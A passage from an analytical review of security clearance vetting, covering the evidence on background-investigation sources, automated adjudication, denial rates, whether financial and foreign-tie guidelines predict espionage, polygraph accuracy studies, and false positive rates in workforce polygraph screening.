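- Two references mentioned that the person had married, or was about to marry, a British citizen.
- A neighbour thought that the person might be behind on some bills, possibly because of a mix-up in the post.
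- A reference remarked that the person spent a lot of money.
- A reference had heard that the person took part in an alcohol programme while stationed in Japan.

Two evaluators with long careers in counterintelligence judged all four to be minor. Kramer and colleagues estimated that the new method cut the resources needed for reinvestigations by about 22%.

The test was well designed because DSS did the work it had proposed to skip, but the sample was too small to settle whether neighbours and references ever expose anything serious. Even if nothing serious turns up in 391 files, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 130. By the rough estimate from the public record, about 1 in 14,000 people with Top Secret clearances will spy within ten years, so a sample of 391 would almost certainly contain no spies.

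About a fifth of the spies in Herbig's database showed unexplained wealth, which a friend or neighbour is well placed to notice. But a remark about someone's spending would also fit many loyal people with expensive tastes.

Trained people also disagreed about what counted as an issue, and every yield figure in these studies depends on thousands of such judgements. The two evaluators would have continued 21 of the 391 investigations that DSS had closed early, and stopped 42 of another 214 that DSS had extended. In one of those 42, DSS had thought the Korean family of a person's naturalised spouse was worth pursuing, and the evaluators had not.

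The people being reinvestigated had already passed at least one check, and three-quarters of the sample of 391 were in the military, where commanders and colleagues can see a good deal of someone's life. The result therefore gives weaker support for skipping references when hiring a stranger.

### Automated screening and social media

Little research as good as Carney's has appeared since, and there seems to be no recent public study that, like Carney's, counts what each source adds to a first investigation. The Pentagon closed PERSEREC on 1 October 2024, according to OPA, the defence personnel research office that housed it. Agencies send the intelligence director's office data such as the speed and number of investigations, but GAO, the audit office of Congress, found more than 60% of the clearance data it reviewed to be unreliable.

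The closest evidence comes from *eAdjudication* (Baweja, Morse and colleagues, 2020), which tested software that reads finished investigations, approves clean files automatically and sends the rest to a human adjudicator. The test covered 6,331 Secret clearance investigations that closed between January 2018 and January 2019. The investigating agency had marked only a third of the files as free of issues, yet adjudicators had approved all but one. The remaining case was undecided, because officials had sent the applicant a formal list of concerns and were waiting for an answer.

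So by this measure, at most one of the software's flags could have been correct. The software flagged very many files because its rules were extremely cautious. For example, a file failed if the applicant had misremembered the month of a graduation. Credit reports caused the most false alarms, although in 1996 they had revealed the most undisclosed issues. The researchers found that they could cut false alarms by about 9% without wrongly approving anyone, partly by letting through cases in which a letter to a former employer had come back undelivered.

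One near-refusal in 6,331 cases probably understates how often the Secret-level process stops someone. The researchers used recently completed cases, which may underrepresent contested denials because those take longer than approvals. They also left out 254 cases without a clear final decision, some of which may have involved people who gave up or left. But two-thirds of the files contained an issue and almost none led to a refusal, and that gap is too large for these omissions to explain. Adjudicators at the Secret level almost never consider what investigators find serious enough to deny a clearance.

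Social media is the main new source since Carney's study. Nextgov's *Should social media affect your security clearance?* (2014) reports that what officials found online led to deeper investigation of 28% of participants in one early trial, though an official described the results so far as a wash. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* gives a figure of about 10% to 20% for two other published pilots. These numbers count leads that seemed worth following up, and many leads come to nothing. They also don't show whether the applicant or a credit report had already revealed the same thing.

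Agencies were slow to use social media in background investigations. In May 2016 they still did not do so or ask applicants about their online identities, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Incorporating Social Media into Federal Background Investigations* (2016). A new directive that month allowed investigators to look. Evanina (2016), then the government's head of counterintelligence, explained its limits to Congress in *Administration Policy on Use of Social Media for Personnel Security Background Investigations*. Investigators could collect only publicly available information about the person under investigation, and could not ask for passwords or make anyone log in to a private account. Someone could therefore hide a foreign contact or an extreme view by changing a privacy setting.

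Agencies used the new power unevenly. One congressman said in the Federation of American Scientists' *Social Media in Security Clearance Investigations* that an Army pilot program had found the checks valuable but expensive and legally awkward. The personnel office planned a trial to measure, among other things, how much of the information was available only on social media, according to Nextgov's *Federal background checks could soon factor in social media* (2016). That is the right thing to measure, but the office does not seem to have published the result.

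Another congressman told the same hearing that these checks would add $100 to $500 to each investigation, and no witness disputed the figure. If social media exposed an undisclosed issue as often as neighbours did in 1996, once in every 43 files, each new issue would cost about $4,300 to $22,000 to find. The real cost would be several times higher, because all of Carney's files contained an issue and most investigations don't.

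## Whether the reasons for denying a clearance predict betrayal

Finding an undisclosed debt or a foreign relative protects an employer only if people with such debts or relatives are more likely to betray the employer. Researchers could test this by following people who were cleared despite such facts and comparing their conduct over the years with that of people whose files were clean, but no public study has done so. The consultancy EASI Consult (2010) reviewed research for the government on the financial guideline and found "virtually no direct empirical evidence" that the guideline predicts how people later treat secrets. No later publication seems to have provided that evidence.

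### How often agencies refuse people, and for what

The newest denial rates by agency come from the intelligence director's *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*, which covers ten intelligence agencies but identifies them only by number. Four denied between 2.6% and 5.9% of initial cases, and the other six denied 0.2% or less. Revocation rates ranged from 0% to 2.3%.

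The last edition to name agencies covered 2015. Jones (2026), in *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, an article for a recruitment site, reproduces its figures:

| Agency | Denied | Revoked |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | 7.0% | 0.6% |
| National Security Agency | 6.1% | 2.3% |
| National Reconnaissance Office | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| FBI | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| State Department | 0.1% | 0.1% |
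| Defense Intelligence Agency | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The FBI refused 38% of its applicants in the 1979 survey, so a rate of 0.1% looks odd. The rate is probably that low because the FBI and the State Department can reject people in an earlier suitability review, and those rejections don't count as clearance denials. Rates also change from year to year. The National Security Agency's was 9.2% in an earlier edition, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year*.

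The Office of the Director of National Intelligence left these figures out of its 2018 report and released the 2019 edition with every percentage redacted. Title 50 of the United States Code still requires an annual figure for Congress, but Jones found no public edition since April 2020.

Jones found that the Defense Department recorded 1,810 denials and revocations among 836,461 closed cases in fiscal year 2021, or about 0.2%. Those cases include decisions on building passes and job suitability, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate for clearances. Newer data may not be much better. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that most of the inaccurate statistics it identified were wrong by 50% or more. In one case that Jones cites, an agency reported deciding 839 Top Secret contractor cases in a quarter, but GAO could find only 142.

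The only public breakdown of reasons covers 486 contractors whom the Defense Department denied clearances in 2017. Adjudicators cited finances in 378 cases (78%), personal conduct in 102, drugs in 66, crime in 63 and foreign influence in 33. Some cases had several reasons.

Investigators come across foreign ties far more often than that suggests. In a sample of 4,247 Top Secret investigations from 2008, EASI Consult counted 2,039 foreign influence issues and 846 financial ones. Foreign influence was also the most common single reason intelligence agencies took over a year to decide a case in 2017. So adjudicators spend a lot of time on foreign ties but rarely deny anyone a clearance because of them. Yet divided loyalties have motivated about as many known spies as money has since 1990.

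### Why the cleared workforce can't settle the question

Agencies reject the applicants they distrust, so the people they clear differ less from one another, and a real warning sign may seem useless. Statisticians call this restriction of range. Undiscovered spies can also make a sign look more important than it is, because an agency that watches people with that sign more closely can catch more of the spies among them and miss more of the others.

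Two hypothetical agencies each have 10,000 applicants in serious debt and 90,000 without debts. At the first, debt triples the risk of betrayal. Its adjudicators refuse half of the indebted applicants, including 25 of the 30 who would have betrayed it. At the second, debt makes no difference to the risk and everyone gets a clearance. But security staff watch people in debt more closely, so they catch 6 of the 10 offenders in that group and only 18 of the 90 in the other.

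| | With debt | Without debt | Risk with debt appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agency, all who would offend if hired | 30 of 10,000 | 90 of 90,000 | 3 times as high |
| First agency, offenders among those cleared | 5 of 5,000 | 90 of 90,000 | The same |
| Second agency, all offenders | 10 of 10,000 | 90 of 90,000 | The same |
| Second agency, offenders caught | 6 of 10,000 | 18 of 90,000 | 3 times as high |

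A researcher with the first agency's staff records would conclude that debt doesn't matter, and might advise the agency to drop a rule that was working. With the second agency's records, the same researcher would recommend refusing people in debt, which would achieve nothing.

Real betrayal is also much rarer than in this example. If about 1 in 9,000 cleared people with debt trouble spies within ten years and agencies catch one spy in ten, a ten-year study of 90,000 such people would include about ten spies, only one of whom would be caught. Agencies could learn more by studying more common outcomes, such as mishandled documents. They have the necessary files because they approve most people with adverse information. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, introducing a 2012 guide to better methods, acknowledged that the scientific quality of personnel security research "often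 varies".

### One comparison of spies with loyal colleagues

Herbig's figures on debt among spies had no comparison group. A 2003 dissertation by Thompson comes closest to providing one, and EASI Consult considered it the most persuasive evidence available. Thompson matched 40 caught spies by sex, age, education, marital status and military status with 40 members of the intelligence community presumed to be loyal. Nineteen of the spies had a history of serious financial trouble, such as bankruptcy, repossession or payments more than 90 days late, compared with four of the presumed loyal group.

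That is a large difference, but each group had only 40 people, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about two to about thirteen. The participants also supplied the information themselves, after the spies had been caught. A spy may prefer to be remembered as desperate rather than greedy, while someone who still needs a clearance has a reason to play down unpaid bills. Both tendencies would exaggerate the gap. The comparison also doesn't show how many of the spies were already in trouble when an adjudicator read their files.

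Even at face value, the result would mean that refusing everyone with bad debts still turns away an estimated 6,300 or so loyal people per spy, rather than about 9,000.

### Whether two adjudicators would agree

A guideline can't predict much if the outcome depends on who reads the file. Malmgren and Dahl (*Judgements about loyalty*, 2025) tested whether it does with 58 people who conduct vetting interviews in the Swedish defence industry. Each read five files of about eight pages on invented applicants. The files differed only in the applicant's sex and connection, through birth, parents or marriage, to Sweden, the United Kingdom, Germany, Brazil or Thailand.

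Swedish guidance treats foreign ties as relevant to a clearance, and four-fifths of the files contained such ties. But the interviewers reported finding relevant information in only 48% of the files. They differed greatly over which countries mattered, and some rated everyone's loyalty more harshly than others did. Interviewers who thought a file contained something relevant rated the applicant's loyalty about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale. Ratings were lowest for people connected to Brazil and Thailand, although nothing else in the files suggested they were less loyal.

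The participants knew these were exercises, and they rated applicants rather than granting or refusing clearances. The three questions about loyalty also didn't measure quite the same thing, which would produce some disagreement. American adjudicators have more detailed written guidelines, so they may agree more often, but there seems to be no recent public test in which they judge identical files. GAO's *DOD Personnel* (2001), which examined how Defense Department adjudicators documented adverse facts, called for more consistency in Top Secret decisions.

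Software gives the same answer to the same file every time, and the Defense Human Resources Activity, the Pentagon body that oversaw PERSEREC, credited automated adjudication with making decisions more consistent. Consistency matters for fairness, but a rule applied consistently, such as one that flags people for misremembering a graduation date, may still not predict betrayal.

### When the file itself is wrong

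Adjudicators also depend on investigators doing the work. In January 2014 the Justice Department accused US Investigations Services (USIS), then the government's largest private supplier of background investigations, of skipping required quality reviews and claiming to have done them. The department alleged that between March 2008 and September 2012 the company released at least 665,000 investigations, about 40% of its total, without those reviews.

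USIS settled in August 2015 by giving up at least $30 million in payments it sought from the government, without a finding of liability. By then the personnel office had let its contracts lapse. Intelligence agencies still attributed the delays in their 2017 figures to the loss of a major investigation company in 2014. Nobody seems to have published a comparison between the people cleared on unreviewed files and everyone else, which would have been a rare chance to measure how much the reviews helped.

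USIS had also worked on the background investigation of Aaron Alexis, who shot and killed twelve people at the Washington Navy Yard on 16 September 2013. He was a contractor with a Secret clearance that the Navy had granted in 2008. Police in Seattle had arrested him in 2004 for shooting out the tyres of a construction worker's car. He left the arrest off his form, then told the investigator that he had deflated the tyres. Staff of the House Oversight Committee found that the investigator never obtained the police report, so the adjudicator didn't learn about the gun.

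Five weeks before the shooting, Alexis told police in Rhode Island that he was hearing voices and that people were following him. The police passed this on to the local naval station. His employer briefly withdrew his access, then restored it without telling the government. The Navy's inquiry concluded that he would have lost his access if the incident had been properly reported.

The shooting was an act of violence by a man who was apparently ill, so it is poor evidence about spies. It does show that a file can leave out serious facts about an applicant. An adjudicator who had known about the gun might still have granted the clearance, given a single arrest and no conviction, but could have taken the gun into account.

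Interim clearances carry a similar risk. The Defense Department denied clearances to 486 contractors in 2017. It had already granted interim eligibility to 165 of them, and 151 of those 165 had hidden a problem that the quick checks missed.

### The case for debt and dishonesty as proxies

Defenders of the guidelines can reasonably argue that they make sense even without evidence that they predict betrayal. Someone in debt has a motive to sell secrets, and someone who lies on a form or ignores rules may do the same with classified documents. An employer can justify rejecting an embezzler without a twenty-year study. The guidelines also keep out people who would steal, drink on duty or lose files, whom no employer would want.

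EASI Consult argues that illegal conduct can disqualify someone as a matter of policy, even if it doesn't predict betrayal. But only two of the nine financial warning signs, dishonest financial practices and tax offences, can be justified this way. The other seven, including ordinary unpaid debt, are justified only if they predict betrayal.

Bad debts count against an applicant for a clearance on the theory that they are a sign of a more general weakness, such as poor self-control, that would also affect how the person handles secrets. If so, people in financial trouble should often have problems with crime or dishonesty too. In 1,437 investigations from 2008, at most 12 of the 113 people with an important financial issue (about 11%) also had an important issue of any other kind, which is roughly what would be expected by chance.

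The best evidence that debt predicts behavior at work comes from a study by Oppler, Lyons and colleagues (2008), as described by EASI Consult. It compared 2,519 federal employees' answers to vetting-form questions about bankruptcy, court judgments and overdue debts with their agency's records of financial misconduct. The misconduct included theft, misuse of official credit cards and illegal gifts. Employees who had reported past financial trouble were more likely to have a misconduct case against them.

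This study has the right design because the forms came before the misconduct. But it counted failing to pay debts as misconduct, which is a weakness. Some of the employees may just have still owed the money they had declared, and that wouldn't help an employer judge their honesty.

Private employers have studied misconduct more thoroughly, particularly through integrity tests, which are questionnaires about honesty and attitudes to theft. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) combined 104 studies and found a correlation of 0.32 between test scores and misconduct at work, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, but 0.15 when researchers used employers' records.

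Even a correlation of 0.15 has some practical value to an employer when misconduct is common. If 10% of staff commit a recorded offence, such a test could divide applicants into two halves with rates of about 14.5% and 5.5%. The split would help very little against spying, which is far rarer.

Criminal records seem to be weaker predictors than many employers assume. Minor, Persico and Weiss (2018), in *Criminal Background and Job Performance*, found that employees with a record were no more likely than others to lose their jobs involuntarily, and much less likely to quit. They were slightly more likely to be dismissed for misconduct, but only in sales jobs. Employers had already chosen to hire these people despite their records, so restriction of range applies here too, and the study provides little evidence about the applicants who were turned away.

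## How accurate the polygraph is

Debts, foreign relatives and old arrests are only indirect evidence of whether someone will betray an employer. A polygraph examiner can ask directly about betrayal, with questions such as "Have you ever passed secrets to a foreign government?" If examiners could reliably tell true answers from false ones, they could catch spies whose background investigations found nothing suspicious.

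### What the examiner does

A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. Before the test, the examiner interviews the person, which can take two hours or more. The examiner goes over the questions so that they both understand them the same way, and tries to convince the person that the machine will expose any lie. Examiners often do this by asking the person to lie about something trivial and then pointing to the reaction on the chart. According to the National Research Council, some examiners use trickery in these demonstrations.

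A strong reaction to one question means little, because some people react strongly to almost everything. Examiners therefore compare reactions to different questions.

In the relevant-irrelevant test, the oldest format, the examiner mixes questions about spying with neutral ones such as "Is today Monday?" A stronger reaction to the spying questions counts as a sign of lying, but loyal employees may also find those questions more alarming. The National Security Agency was screening staff with this format when the Council published its review in 2003. Don Grubin, a forensic psychiatrist who led the introduction of polygraph tests for sex offenders in Britain, thinks nobody should use this format. He said so in *The Polygraph*, a debate with the psychologist Aldert Vrij published by CREST, a British security research centre.

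The comparison question test adds questions that make almost anyone uncomfortable, such as whether the person has ever stolen something small from work. The examiner implies that a "yes" would look bad, so most people say "no", and the examiner assumes that they are lying or at least unsure. In theory, a loyal person worries more about this question than about spying, which she can honestly deny, while a spy worries more about the spying question. In another version, the examiner tells people to lie on the comparison questions. The Test of Espionage and Sabotage, which the Energy Department chose for screening its staff, uses the comparison format.

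The concealed information test is used to find out whether a person knows details of a crime, rather than whether they are lying. Suppose someone stole a hard drive, and only the thief and the investigators know that it was in a filing cabinet. The examiner asks whether it was in a desk, a safe, a cabinet and so on, and looks for a stronger reaction to the right answer. With six options, an innocent person has a one in six chance of reacting most strongly to the right one, and about a 3% chance of doing so on two questions in a row. Vrij considers this the best polygraph test. But the examiner has to know the details of a particular event, so the test can't screen staff when nobody knows whether anything has happened.

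### Why a reaction doesn't prove a lie

Nobody has found a bodily response that occurs only when people lie. Fear of being disbelieved, anger and nervousness can all produce the same changes on the chart as lying. The National Research Council noted that truthful people may react like liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or know that others think they are guilty.

The direct evidence on whether polygraph accuracy differs by race is limited and mixed. In one set of 1,141 tests from government training classes, truthful African American examinees failed significantly more often than truthful white examinees, but nobody published a report on those data. A study of 375 similar tests found no reliable difference.

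A reaction on the polygraph can be a useful sign of lying even if it has other causes, just as a fever is useful to doctors even though many illnesses cause it. The test's usefulness depends on how often truthful people and liars react differently, which researchers can measure. They have also found that examinees can deliberately lower the test's accuracy.

### What the 2003 review found

In 1999 the Energy Department, which runs America's nuclear weapons laboratories, began a polygraph programme covering about 1,300 employees in sensitive jobs. A year later it grew to include several thousand more. Senator Jeff Bingaman asked for a scientific study, saying that the scientists at Los Alamos and Sandia deserved to know whether the polygraph gave valid results. The National Research Council set up a committee to review the evidence, particularly on screening.

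The National Research Council committee searched the literature systematically and found 57 studies good enough to analyse. All of them concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes, and the committee included them because there was too little research on screening to judge accuracy from that alone. The quality of the research was generally low, and most of the relevant studies would not have met the usual standard for funding by America's main science agencies.

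In a typical laboratory study, some participants commit a mock crime, such as a pretend theft, and others don't. Examiners then test them all. The committee analysed 52 laboratory datasets, covering 3,099 tests. Most participants were students, military trainees or other volunteers, and the median dataset had only 48 people.

The National Research Council committee summarised each dataset with an accuracy index, which is the chance that a randomly chosen liar's chart will look more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful person's. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.0. The laboratory datasets had a median of 0.86, and half fell between 0.81 and 0.91. Seven field datasets, with 582 tests from real investigations, had a median of 0.89 and ranged from 0.71 to almost 1.

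The committee warned that the index is not the percentage of correct results, but Grubin and Vrij both described the finding as 80% to 90% accuracy. If scores follow a bell curve and the examiner sets the threshold so that truthful people fail at the same rate that liars pass, an index of 0.86 means about 78% of decisions are correct, and the range from 0.81 to 0.91 means about 73% to 83%. At an index of 0.86, an examiner who failed only 10% of truthful people would catch about 60% of liars.

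The results also varied widely between studies. In studies where about 10% of truthful people failed, examiners caught from 43% to 100% of the liars. The committee could not explain the differences by test format, sample size, funding or study quality. Newer studies did not show higher accuracy than older ones.

The committee concluded that specific-incident tests can distinguish lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least among people like those in the studies. It thought accuracy in practice was probably lower. Medical tests usually do worse in ordinary clinics than in the trials that introduced them, because the trials use clear-cut cases and expert staff, as polygraph research does. The committee also found essentially no evidence on whether the polygraph adds anything to what other methods already reveal, which matters for an employer who will run a background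 check anyway.

### How little is known about screening

A vetting examiner doesn't know whether anything has happened, so she has to ask broad questions, such as whether an engineer has ever mishandled classified information. The engineer may remember leaving a screen unlocked and be unsure whether that counts, so she may react strongly even though she answered honestly. Broad security questions also resemble the broad comparison questions, which makes any difference in reactions to the two harder to see.

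Grubin thinks the main difficulty with covering several issues in one test is that the examiner gets less data on each. Three questions about one theft, each asked three times, give nine readings on the same issue. If the three questions concern different issues, there are only three readings on each. More issues also mean more chances of a false alarm. A truthful person with a 10% chance of failing on each of four separate issues would have a 34% chance of failing at least one.

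The committee discussed seven studies that tried to measure accuracy in screening, but three fell below its minimum standards. In one experiment by Barland, Honts and Barger (1989), examiners missed 66% of the guilty participants. Two small pilot studies of pre-employment tests had results in the bottom quarter of all the studies the committee analysed.

The government's polygraph school ran three trials of the Test of Espionage and Sabotage. In the only one that met the committee's standards, examiners caught about 85% of the liars and wrongly failed about 22% of the truthful participants. The committee put the test's accuracy index at 0.90 but thought the study's design made the test look more accurate than it was. Participants who had been told to lie confessed as soon as an examiner accused them. When a truthful participant kept denying the accusation, the examiner could look for an innocent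 explanation of the reaction, and the researchers then dropped some of these participants, which removed some of the false positives. Unfinished reports on two later trials, from 1997 and 2001, did little to ease the committee's concerns.

In several of these experiments, examiners could often tell that someone was lying but not which answer was the lie. An examiner who follows up on the wrong question may get a minor confession and stop before discovering a serious matter.

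Only one of the seven studies, Brownlie, Johnson and Knill (1998), covered real screening. It analyzed 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. The examiners asked about convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use, and the accuracy index was 0.81. They scored the charts by overall impression, so other examiners might do better or worse.

Philip Crewson's review for the Defense Department's polygraph institute, published by the American Polygraph Association (2003), found two field studies of screening, with 200 and 733 people. On average, examiners caught 59% of the liars and wrongly failed 10% of the truthful people. Crewson did not assess the quality of the studies. He found that screening mammograms did better, catching 79% of cancers and wrongly flagging 8% of healthy women.

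An accuracy index of about 0.8 therefore seems a reasonable working figure for screening. At that accuracy, an examiner who failed 10% of truthful people would catch a little under half of the liars. The evidence for this figure comes mostly from people lying about mock crimes or ordinary misconduct. No study measures how often the test catches real spies in a workforce, and the National Research Council found that agencies did not collect data in a form that would show it.

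### Reviews since 2003

The American Polygraph Association, the largest professional body for examiners, commissioned its own analysis partly in response to the 2003 review. Gougler, Nelson and colleagues combined 38 studies covering 3,723 tests in *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques* (2011). They found that examiners' decisions were correct 89% of the time on single-issue tests and 85% of the time on tests about several issues. For the Test of Espionage and Sabotage, the figure was 84% or 86%, depending on how examiners scored the charts.

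These are percentages of correct decisions, so they imply much better accuracy than the committee's index of 0.86, despite the similar numbers. But they leave out inconclusive tests, which made up 12.5% of the tests about several issues. Counting those as incorrect lowers the 85% to about 74%.

In the association's analysis, Gougler and colleagues excluded two techniques whose studies reported more than 99% accuracy. The techniques' developers had taken part in that research, and one study dropped a truthful participant who had made a false confession. Excluding the techniques was sensible and went against some of the profession's more extravagant claims. But the remaining studies also came largely from a small field in which researchers often worked as examiners or used confessions to decide who had lied, which is a reason to trust the analysis less.

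The largest later analysis is *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021). It covers 138 datasets with 11,053 decisions, and 43% of the datasets appeared after the committee finished collecting studies. The correlation between the truth and the test result was 0.69, equivalent to an accuracy index of 0.91. The analysis excludes broad pre-employment screening tests, so it provides little evidence about vetting.

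| Review | Tests covered | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| National Research Council | 52 laboratory datasets | About 78%, converted from an index of 0.86 |
| National Research Council | 7 field datasets | About 81%, converted from an index of 0.89 |
| Gougler and colleagues | Tests about one issue | 89%, leaving out inconclusive tests |
| Gougler and colleagues | Tests about several issues | 85%, leaving out inconclusive tests |
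| Honts and colleagues | 11 studies with middling results | 86%, leaving out inconclusive tests |

Honts and colleagues point out that people judging lies unaided are right only about 54% of the time, and the polygraph is clearly more accurate. An employer would learn more from a comparison with trained interviewers. Vrij says some interview methods have reached 75% accuracy or more in research.

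In *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, the critics Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) concluded that, despite the newer studies, the quality of the research had changed little and the committee's conclusions still stood. They also argued that proponents had misrepresented the 2003 review as support for accuracy of 90% or better.

Honts and colleagues' index of 0.91 is at the top of the committee's middle range of 0.81 to 0.91. The two sides are therefore closer on what the studies report than the tone of the debate suggests, and they disagree mainly about whether to believe the studies.

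### Confessions and low stakes

To measure accuracy in real investigations, researchers have to know who was lying, and they usually find out from confessions. But examiners press for a confession mainly when someone fails the test.

Suppose examiners tested 100 guilty suspects and decided every result by tossing a coin. About 50 would fail, and half of those might confess under questioning. The rest would pass and would not be questioned. A researcher who studied only the 25 or so confessions would find that everyone who confessed had failed the test, and might wrongly conclude that the test detects every guilty suspect.

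Ruscio (2005), in *Exploring Controversies in the Art and Science of Polygraph Testing*, found this problem in a study of 552 criminal suspects by Murray (1989). Examiners judged 239 of them deceptive, and 104 of those confessed. Confessions by other people showed that three of the 239 were innocent. Murray counted those three as the only errors and reported 99.4% accuracy, which assumes the test was right about the 427 people whose guilt or innocence nobody had confirmed. *Analyzing Iacono's Thought Experiment (2019)*, a reply in the polygraph association's journal, criticises how Iacono constructed a similar argument, but Ruscio's example uses real cases.

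Examiners also usually know something about the case, which can affect how they ask questions and read charts. Ruscio describes a 1986 test in which the television programme *60 Minutes* hired three polygraph firms to investigate a camera theft that had not happened. Producers told each examiner that a different employee was the likely culprit, and each examiner failed that employee and cleared the others. Three examiners are far too few to estimate how common such bias is. Grubin argues that supervision and quality control can reduce it.

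Honts and colleagues accept that the field research is weak and call the sameness of its methods disturbing. They point to two studies that did not rely on confessions and instead tested pairs of people who flatly contradicted each other. One person in each pair was presumably lying, so a test that is right 90% of the time should pass one and fail the other in about 82% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Researchers can therefore estimate accuracy from the share of split results without knowing who lied.

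The paired studies found accuracy at least as high as that of the average field study. But an examiner who has just failed one person in a pair may expect the other to pass, which would make the test look more accurate than it is. In *Fallacies in the estimation of the validity of the Comparison Question Polygraph*, Ben-Shakhar and Iacono (2021) disputed the reasoning of Ginton, who developed the paired approach.

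Laboratory studies avoid the problem of confessions because the researchers decide who lies. Proponents say that these studies underestimate accuracy, since a student who has pretended to steal something has much less to fear than a spy. Critics reply that innocent people also have more to fear in real life, and may react more strongly to the accusation. The committee found no clear theoretical answer.

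Honts and colleagues compared polygraph studies with different stakes. The correlation between truth and test result was 0.61 when participants had nothing at stake, 0.65 when they had some incentive, and 0.76 in real cases. They concluded that higher stakes make the test more accurate.

But the real cases are also the ones in which researchers relied on confessions. In the laboratory studies, an incentive made only a small difference, which was not statistically significant. The jump in real cases could therefore come from higher stakes, biased samples, or both, and the analysis can't separate them.

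Agencies also choose how to treat doubtful results. Honts and colleagues describe a 2016 criminal case in which an FBI official testified that the bureau cared much more about missing liars than about failing truthful people, and treated inconclusive results as deceptive. Honts calculated from government data that, under this policy, only 17% of innocent people would avoid an interrogation. That figure comes from criminal investigations and may not apply to vetting. Still, an employer can't infer an agency's error rate from the test's accuracy in research.

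### Computers and AI

Computers have scored polygraph charts for decades. In 2003 the committee thought computers might in theory score charts more accurately than examiners, because they can use more of the chart, but it found no evidence that they did. It expected any gain to be modest.

An AI model might find patterns that examiners and older software miss. To learn them, it would need thousands of charts from people known to have lied or told the truth. If developers labeled the charts using confessions, the model would learn mostly from liars whom examiners had already caught. If they used mock crimes, it would learn how people react when little is at stake. No analysis can tell a frightened loyal employee from a frightened spy if their charts are the same.

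Other sensors, such as eye trackers, may help in some kinds of investigation. The Centre for Forensic Neuroscience, a commercial firm, describes a 2026 study in *Scientific Reports* in which the same people took one concealed information test with eye tracking and another with a polygraph. Eye tracking was more accurate, but the tests also differed in presentation, number of questions, repetition and scoring, so the sensor may not explain the difference. Both tests looked for knowledge of a specific fact, so neither would suit routine vetting.

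No public study seems to have measured AI-based lie detection on people going through security screening. *Lie Detection*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, concludes that even systematic methods, including physiological ones, fall well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. An employer offered an AI lie detector should therefore ask how it performed on people who were answering real screening questions and whose data was not used to train it. The employer should also ask whether the researchers established who was truthful without relying on the detector or on a confession that followed from it.

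## What happens when a whole workforce is screened by polygraph

A test with an accuracy index of 0.8 would be useful to a detective with two suspects. Screening thousands of employees is harder because spies are far rarer than the sick patients in the clinic example. The clinic wrongly flagged about twelve healthy people for each sick person it caught. The National Research Council calculated this kind of ratio, called the false positive index, for polygraph screening.

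### Deriving the false positive index

The index depends on three quantities:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the workforce who are spies.
- s, the sensitivity, is the share of spies who fail the test.
- f, the false positive rate, is the share of innocent people who fail it.

In a workforce of N people, pN are spies, and s × pN of them fail. The other (1 − p)N are innocent, and f × (1 − p)N of them fail. Dividing the innocent failures by the guilty ones gives:

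false positive index = ((1 − p) × f) ÷ (p × s)

The chance that someone who fails is a spy, the positive predictive value, is 1 ÷ (1 + index).

An agency can't choose s and f separately, because both depend on how suspicious a chart must look before the examiner fails someone. The National Research Council's committee linked them with a simple model in which charts that look more deceptive get higher scores. Truthful people's scores follow a bell curve, and liars' scores follow another of the same width with a higher average.

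The accuracy index, A, is the chance that a random liar outscores a random truthful person. The distance between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations, is d = √2 × z(A), where z(A) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share A of the area to its left. For A = 0.90, z is 1.28 and d is 1.81.

To catch 80% of liars, the examiner must set the threshold z(0.80), or 0.84, standard deviations below the liars' average. That is 1.81 − 0.84 = 0.97 standard deviations above the truthful average, and the 16.6% of truthful people who score higher are false positives.

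The National Research Council applied the model to 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. With the false positive rate rounded to 16%, 8 spies and 1,598 innocent people fail, so only about 1 in 200 of those who fail is a spy. The other 2 spies pass, as do 8,392 innocent employees.

If the same examiners tested 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, 4,000 guilty people and 800 innocent people would fail. A suspect who failed would have an 83% chance of being guilty.

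At an accuracy of 0.80, which is more realistic for screening, an examiner who catches half the liars also fails 11.7% of truthful people. If half of a group of suspects are guilty, the index is (0.5 × 0.117) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.23 truthful people failed for each guilty person caught, and 81% of those who fail are guilty. If only 1 person in 1,000 is a spy, the index is about 232, and 0.4% of those who fail are spies.

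The National Research Council calculated the index for a range of cases. These figures assume that the test catches half the offenders.

| Base rate | A = 0.90 | A = 0.80 | A = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.63 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 1 in 100 | 7 | 23 | 41 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 70 | 232 | 411 |

Raising accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 would be a remarkable improvement and would cut the number of false alarms per guilty person caught by about two-thirds. Testing a group in which 1 person in 10 is guilty, rather than 1 in 1,000, would cut that number by 99%.

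Spies are probably much rarer than 1 in 1,000. If the share were 1 in 14,000, roughly the ten-year rate for people with Top Secret clearances, about 3,300 innocent people would fail for each spy caught. The committee warned against taking the model's figures literally, but thought that any credible alternative would give results of the same order of magnitude.

Lesser violations are more common than spying, and telling a spouse something classified is probably far more common. If 1 employee in 10 had done that, about two innocent people would fail for each offender caught. Polygraph screening is therefore better suited to finding minor violations than to finding spies.

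### Strict and lenient thresholds

An agency can reduce false alarms by requiring a more suspicious chart before it fails anyone. But more spies then pass, as these figures for the same 10,000 employees and ten spies show.

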